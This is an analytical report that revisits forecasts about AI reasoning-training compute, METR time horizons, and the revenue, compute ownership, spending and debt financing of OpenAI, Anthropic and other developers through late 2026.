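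Erdil's estimate was too high. In September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek disclosed the cost in the supplement to their Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, the later training of R1 took 41,000 and preparing example data took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours costs $294,000, less than a third of Erdil's estimate. This excludes V3 and the trial runs on a smaller model.

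The disclosure also shows that 6e23 FLOP can't be right for R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it on 512 chips for 198 hours. Those chips could have done at most 5.5e23 FLOP in that time, even at the peak speed Erdil assumed for an H800. At 23% utilization, all 147,000 chip-hours would give about 1.8e23 FLOP.

The true FLOP count may be far lower. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by the same method, each step used 32 problems with 16 answers each, or 512 answers, compared with 65,536 in Erdil's calculation. If R1-Zero used the same batch size, his formula gives only about 5e21 FLOP, and the chips ran at around 1% of their peak speed. Erdil had considered utilization below 5% unrealistic. For You's argument, though, chip time matters more than FLOP because developers run out of chips, and R1's reasoning training took about 5.5% as much chip time as V3's pre-training.

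### When reasoning training catches up

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and a chart from the announcement shows that o3 had ten times as much training compute. The presenters did not explain what the chart measured. Josh You thought it counted only reasoning training, because an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scored about 25% on AIME, a difficult high school mathematics competition. A model with so little training in total would probably have done very badly.

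The chart gives only the ratio between the two models, so Josh You used R1 as a stand-in for o1. Their scores were very close, with o1 ahead on six of the 11 benchmarks that DeepSeek compared, but similar scores do not prove similar training. He thought o1 was probably the larger model, since it cost much more to run. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens and DeepSeek $2.20, though Erdil attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin. In a LessWrong comment, You also cited reports that OpenAI was using enormous amounts of training compute on this series of models.

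The largest training runs had passed 1e26 FLOP, about 170 times Erdil's figure for R1, and were growing around 4x a year. At 10x every four months, reasoning training would grow 1,000x a year and gain on the largest runs by a factor of 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250. It would therefore catch up in

log 170 ÷ log 250 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

Reasoning training would catch up in about 8 months if it grew tenfold every three months, or in about 15 months if it grew tenfold every five. Josh You wrote that the two would probably converge by 2026.

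The growth is so fast that a tenfold error in the starting point moves the date by only five months.

| Starting point | FLOP | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| o1 used ten times Erdil's figure for R1 | 6e24 | 6 |
| Erdil's figure for R1 | 6e23 | 11 |
| DeepSeek's chip-hours at 23% utilization | 1.8e23 | 14 |
| R1-Zero with the smaller model's batch | 5e21 | 22 |

If utilization was normal, DeepSeek's disclosure pushes the estimated crossing back by less than three months. The 1% utilization in the last row would push it back by almost a year, but developers would then run short of chips well before they reached 1e26 FLOP.

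Josh You had other evidence that reasoning training was still small. Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours, or around 1e23 FLOP, for the reasoning training of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. That was under 1% of the pre-training compute of the Llama model it started from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed under 1e20 FLOP. These figures are weak evidence about o1 or o3, because Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on solutions written by other companies' reasoning models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had written in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reasoning training was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working to scale up to hundreds of millions and billions. Josh You could not tell whether the $0.1 million and $1 million figures described real models. But hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 1e26 FLOP, so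 Amodei evidently thought the reasoning training of existing models was well below that.

He also gave several reasons why growth might stall before the crossing. Suitable problems are scarce, and developers may struggle to write or generate enough varied ones. The training might not carry over well to subjects whose answers are harder to check than those in mathematics and coding. Developers might also need so many experiments that the final run is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI later gave similar reasons for OpenAI's decision not to put more compute into GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. Expanding this kind of training takes testing, time and high-quality data, and OpenAI was in a hurry.

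Josh You said only that a slowdown in compute growth "may" slow the models' progress, since better data and algorithms might be responsible for most of the gains so far. People at the AI companies sounded more optimistic than his forecast. He thought it very likely that they could improve on o3, as they had direct knowledge of the next models.

### What developers have disclosed since

xAI seems to have reached the crossing within two months. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart of the model's training compute. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads the chart as showing about as much reasoning training as pre-training. If half of Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP went into reasoning training, that is 2.5e26 FLOP, more than ten times what You's trend from R1 gives for that month. xAI already had a very large cluster and gave reasoning training a big share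 of it, rather than scaling up gradually along the trend.

Other developers were slower. SemiAnalysis reported in June 2025 that AI companies generally still spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. By November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite spending equally on the two but were "probably not far off". That is close to You's date, although Ord's view was an informed guess, because the companies keep the figures confidential.

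The clearest later disclosure comes from Cursor, which makes coding software. According to the marketing firm Digital Applied, Cursor increased reinforcement learning 20-fold for its Composer 1.5 model, and this added training used more compute than pre-training the base model had. For Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) cites an outside estimate that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute. This shows that reasoning training can outgrow pre-training, but it isn't quite what Josh You predicted, because he compared reasoning training with the largest training runs in the world, while Cursor started from smaller models that others had already trained.

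### Longer answers or better training?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that reasoning training has helped mainly by making long answers useful. In an October 2025 analysis (Ord, 2025), he divided the gains on three benchmarks into improvement at a fixed answer length and improvement from letting the model write more. Longer answers accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains. This matters because a developer pays for training once but pays for long answers every time someone uses the model.

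According to Ord, Josh You had objected to an earlier version of this claim because he thought the jump in answer length was a one-off and further gains would come from more reasoning training. Dan Hendrycks also objected, saying that the training makes models much better even at the same answer length. Ord wrote *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* partly in response, and considers it clear evidence against both objections.

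The paper relies on charts that OpenAI published. On AIME, letting o1 use 100 times as much computing per answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing its reasoning training 100-fold raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for training is half as steep, so Ord calculates that going from 20% to 80% through training would take a 10,000-fold increase. Likewise, o3's tenfold increase in training improved performance about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

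Ord agrees with You about what happens when reasoning training catches up with pre-training. While reasoning training is a tiny part of the total, increasing it tenfold barely raises that total. Once it equals pre-training, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5-fold. Applying Ord's ratio to You's growth rates, 1,000x annual growth in reasoning training is worth about a 32-fold increase in answer length each year (the square root of 1,000), while 4x annual growth is worth only a doubling.

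Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which Josh You commented on but did not write, accepts that the gains come largely with longer answers. But it questions the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on a few points from charts without numbers on the compute axis. At much smaller scales, one newer training method improved scores more than twice as steeply as DeepSeek's. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. The article estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall 5x to 10x a year, though cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

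Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, makes a different objection. A longer task takes more computing, just as it takes a person more hours, so a model that spends more on it is not necessarily less economical. The important measure is the model's cost relative to a human's, and Redwood suspects that increases in this relative cost explain little of the progress in 2025.

Ord has the better evidence about the first reasoning models, and even critics accept the main point. The evidence on You's claim about later gains is much less settled. SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, so 18 months of improvement came from later stages of training. o3 also matched o1's scores with a third of the tokens, which is a gain from training by Ord's own measure. That gain took a lot of compute, but developers still had enough for it.

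### Progress after the forecast

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long a skilled person needs to do the task. If the end of very fast growth in reasoning training had slowed progress, time horizons should be growing more slowly than before.

Growth in METR's time horizons has not slowed so far. METR used to estimate that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3x a year. The plot it used until November 2026 showed a doubling every four months, or 8x a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the plot with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom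 America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the pace even higher, at 10x a year, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of compute. Josh You had used the same reasoning to predict an earlier slowdown, and the newer prediction could still come true in 2027.

The growth rate is fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to include uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons may also be a poor guide to everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal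 data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Progress is also weaker on tasks whose answers a program can't check, where Josh You expected reasoning training to have trouble. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

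Fast progress on checkable tasks is consistent with the compute forecast, because other things, such as AI's help with research, may have made up for slower growth in reasoning training. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on a benchmark index has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, and thinks AI probably drove much of this, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR has no decisive evidence. The largest developers may also have reached the crossing later than You expected, or found ways to get more from each unit of compute. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how much reasoning training these companies do.

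## October 2025 to November 2026: what AI companies earn and spend on computing

The 2024 report on scaling gave little evidence that any company would pay $200 billion for the chips needed for a training run of 2e29 FLOP. Josh You and his coauthors suggested that a model like GPT-5 earning over $20 billion in its first year would be a sign that a company might.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and replaced it with GPT-5.2 on December 11. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI earned about $6 billion between those releases. The company ended the year with annualized revenue (recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) of just over $20 billion. You and Bye (2026) reported in *An update on AI's most important number* that this had passed $40 billion by late August 2026. If revenue grew steadily from the end of 2025 to late August,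 OpenAI would have earned about another $19 billion by GPT-5's first anniversary, for a total of about $25 billion.

OpenAI therefore passed the $20 billion mark, but GPT-5 alone did not. GPT-5 was the flagship model for only four months, and even the $6 billion includes revenue from everything else OpenAI sold. The company total is probably the better test, since investors fund companies rather than single models.

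### How OpenAI spent its 2024 computing budget

In October 2025, Epoch AI published *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*. Epoch AI started from documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024, which The Information and The New York Times reported on. They gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only one year's share of it. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure:

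$3 billion + 2 × $1 billion = $5 billion for research and development (R&D)

If OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years, R&D would come to $6 billion.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's new models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The cost is about $400 million using the middle of each range, $130 million using the low ends and $1.2 billion using the high ends. Most other models were much cheaper. GPT-4o would have cost under $30 million if it took 2e25 FLOP at 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. The final runs together cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of spending on R&D computing. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D.

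The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, so the totals are approximate, but they fit OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and its reported heavy losses. The finding that final runs took a small share of R&D spending is fairly robust. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, its final run would have been less than a quarter of R&D spending.

The cost of a final run is therefore a poor measure of a model's development cost. GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's spending on R&D computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. For this reason, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A competitor that learns what worked can skip many of those experiments and get similar results for much less money.

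### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Luke Emberson, Josh You and Venkat Somala estimated in April 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI reported that Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in its own TPU chips. The institute estimates chip sales from financial reports and company disclosures.

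OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated how much computing each leading developer used. He turned these estimates into a regular dataset in September, with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centers: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The amount of computing this power supports depends on the chips. Including its share of the server and network, an Nvidia H100 needs 1,453 watts. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast. Josh You assumed that OpenAI added chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, which gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.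 Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks this estimate against spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at market rental prices implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

The estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI is a rival, so its number may be biased. It is also hard to reconcile with spending, because 1.4 GW would be about 75% of OpenAI's power capacity, while Anthropic spent only 42% as much on computing. Anthropic may have spent less because it added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. One Amazon campus in Indiana gave it about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total of over a million is plausible. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain, because Google and Meta also use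 chips for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
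| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 3.5 million, which is 22% of 16 million or 30% of 12 million. You's range of 20% to 30% comes from these two percentages.

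### How long can OpenAI and Anthropic outgrow the industry?

Josh You expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep increasing their share of the world's AI computing power through 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast was for "low double-digit" gigawatts that year. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, its power capacity would grow about 2.5x a year, down from 3x in 2024 and 2025. Some outside analysts expected both companies to reach 5 or 6 GW by the end of 2026. Because newer chips do more per watt, Epoch AI inferred that the companies' computing power would grow roughly 4x for another year. Josh You expected the world's total to grow about 3x, because large cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by only about 70% a year.

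In Josh You's example, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Their share rises by a third each year, so it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep growing 4x a year, capital spending would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise computing at the leading companies would grow more slowly, though he doesn't expect progress to stall.

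OpenAI and Anthropic could pass half of the world's AI computing earlier than the illustration suggests. They would do so in early 2028 instead of mid-2029 if the world's stock grew 2.5x a year instead of 3x. Chip sales have grown 2.5x a year, according to Juniewicz and You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, reaches a similar date in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026). He estimates that about a third of the computing coming online in 2026 is for these two companies. That fits You's numbers, since quadrupling their computing would take 27% of new capacity if the world's stock tripled and 37% if it grew 2.5x.

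In April 2026, Josh You considered whether the war in Iran might interrupt this growth. He judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail it, but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

### Revenue

Demand has grown even faster than computing. Using company disclosures and press reports, You and Bye estimate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The 2026 increase is equivalent to 7.5x a year, compared with 4.7x in 2025. They attribute much of the acceleration to coding agents, which became far more useful around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

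Anthropic's revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Epoch AI had earlier extrapolated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion. Anthropic seems to have done so by the end of March, at well under $30 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

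You and Bye do not forecast when growth will slow. Coding agents might have caused one last spurt, as ChatGPT's launch caused an earlier one, or better models might keep opening new markets. They expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually if the companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion within a year, even if the models stop improving then. They also calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this extrapolation "very" naive, and use it to show that either growth slows by then or AI transforms the economy.

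Growth already seemed to be slowing in August, since combined revenue had nearly doubled in the first quarter but then took about four months to double again. Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering (IPO) later gave much better evidence of a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. Its quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, but 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7x a year, well above the tripling in You and Bye's calculation. The filing also supports the press reports they relied on, since $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, close to the $65 billion reported for July.

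### Spending on computing

In November 2026, You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared this growth with OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or close to $40 billion a year. About 3.1 years separate the middle of 2023 from the middle of that quarter, so the growth rate is easy to check:

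$40 billion ÷ $0.433 billion ≈ 92

92^(1/3.1) ≈ 4.3

That is close to 4x, but growth was uneven. Reported spending of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025 implies growth of 5.8x in 2024 and 2.7x in 2025. Growth then sped up again. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure rose 382% from a year earlier, or 4.8x.

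OpenAI's spending fits a threefold yearly increase a little less well. It spent about $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, a 2.4-fold increase, and has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, which would be a 3.1-fold increase.

Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, however, because prices change. In most years chips get cheaper relative to their performance, so computing power grows faster than spending, but in 2026 rental prices rose by about 30%. Anthropic also bought about $5 billion of computing, around half of its total, under short-term agreements in the third quarter. It told investors that this costs significantly more than long-term capacity, so some of its 4.8-fold increase in spending reflects higher prices.

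### Could one training run use 26% of AI capacity?

This figure assumed that one company would hold 33% of the world's AI chips and use 80% of them for training, and neither assumption fit 2025 well. Google owned about 25% of the chips, but its AI developer, DeepMind, used only around 10% of all those operating worldwide, and OpenAI used 11%. R&D took about 74% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 but only about half in 2025, as more went to serving customers. At Anthropic, R&D took about 60% in 2025.

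So even if OpenAI had put all its R&D computing into one run at the end of 2025, that run would have used only 5% or 6% of the world's capacity. Actual runs are smaller. GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s in mid-2024, or 1% to 2.5% of the world's total, which was probably around 4 million H100-equivalents.

The share could be much higher by the end of 2030. In You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together then have about 80% of the world's computing. If they split this evenly and each used half for R&D, a run that took all of one company's R&D computing would use 20% of the world's total. To reach 26%, a company would have to use a larger share for R&D or have much more computing than the other. Patel expects companies to shift computing from inference back to R&D. But a company would also have to stop most of its experiments for months, and the 2024 budget suggests that experiments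 use most of the computing.

The 26% figure therefore looks too high, though it is not impossible. Even so, one company may soon have the 6 GW needed for a 2e29 FLOP training run. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027 and still uses half for R&D, it will have those 6 GW three years early.

### Profits and debt

Companies' ability to keep paying for this growth depends partly on whether their models earn back what they cost. During GPT-5's four months, OpenAI took in $6 billion of revenue and spent about $4 billion on inference, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration took nearly all of that, and OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. Sevilla and colleagues compared the $2 billion with the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D in the four months before the release, and concluded that GPT-5 probably did not recoup its development costs.

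The choice of four months is somewhat arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and some of that R&D will also help later models. At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months as the flagship to cover the $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Epoch AI has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but says that neither company reviews or endorses its analyses.

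Anthropic's results in 2026 are more encouraging. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, after paying for both R&D and inference. It lost $567 million in the third quarter, but this included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Over the first nine months, its operating loss was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Anthropic came this close to breaking even while its spending on computing was growing nearly fivefold, so it does not depend on investors the way OpenAI did in 2025. But price competition could change that. Anthropic reported that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

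Companies can also borrow. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for Google TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, then repays its lenders from the lease payments. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, covers part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data center projects, and Google provides similar support for that debt.

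Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The interest rates show how much this depends on Broadcom and Google. Lenders accepted 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't support, partly because that debt is also repaid last. The large cloud companies are less able to help than before. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the capital spending of five of them was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

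Hutcheson wrote in August, before AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. Falling share prices can make new loans more expensive, but they do not cancel loans lenders have already committed.

By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch, $447.5 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027. That first year's payments slightly exceed Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter, so its revenue has to keep growing just to pay for the computing it has already ordered.
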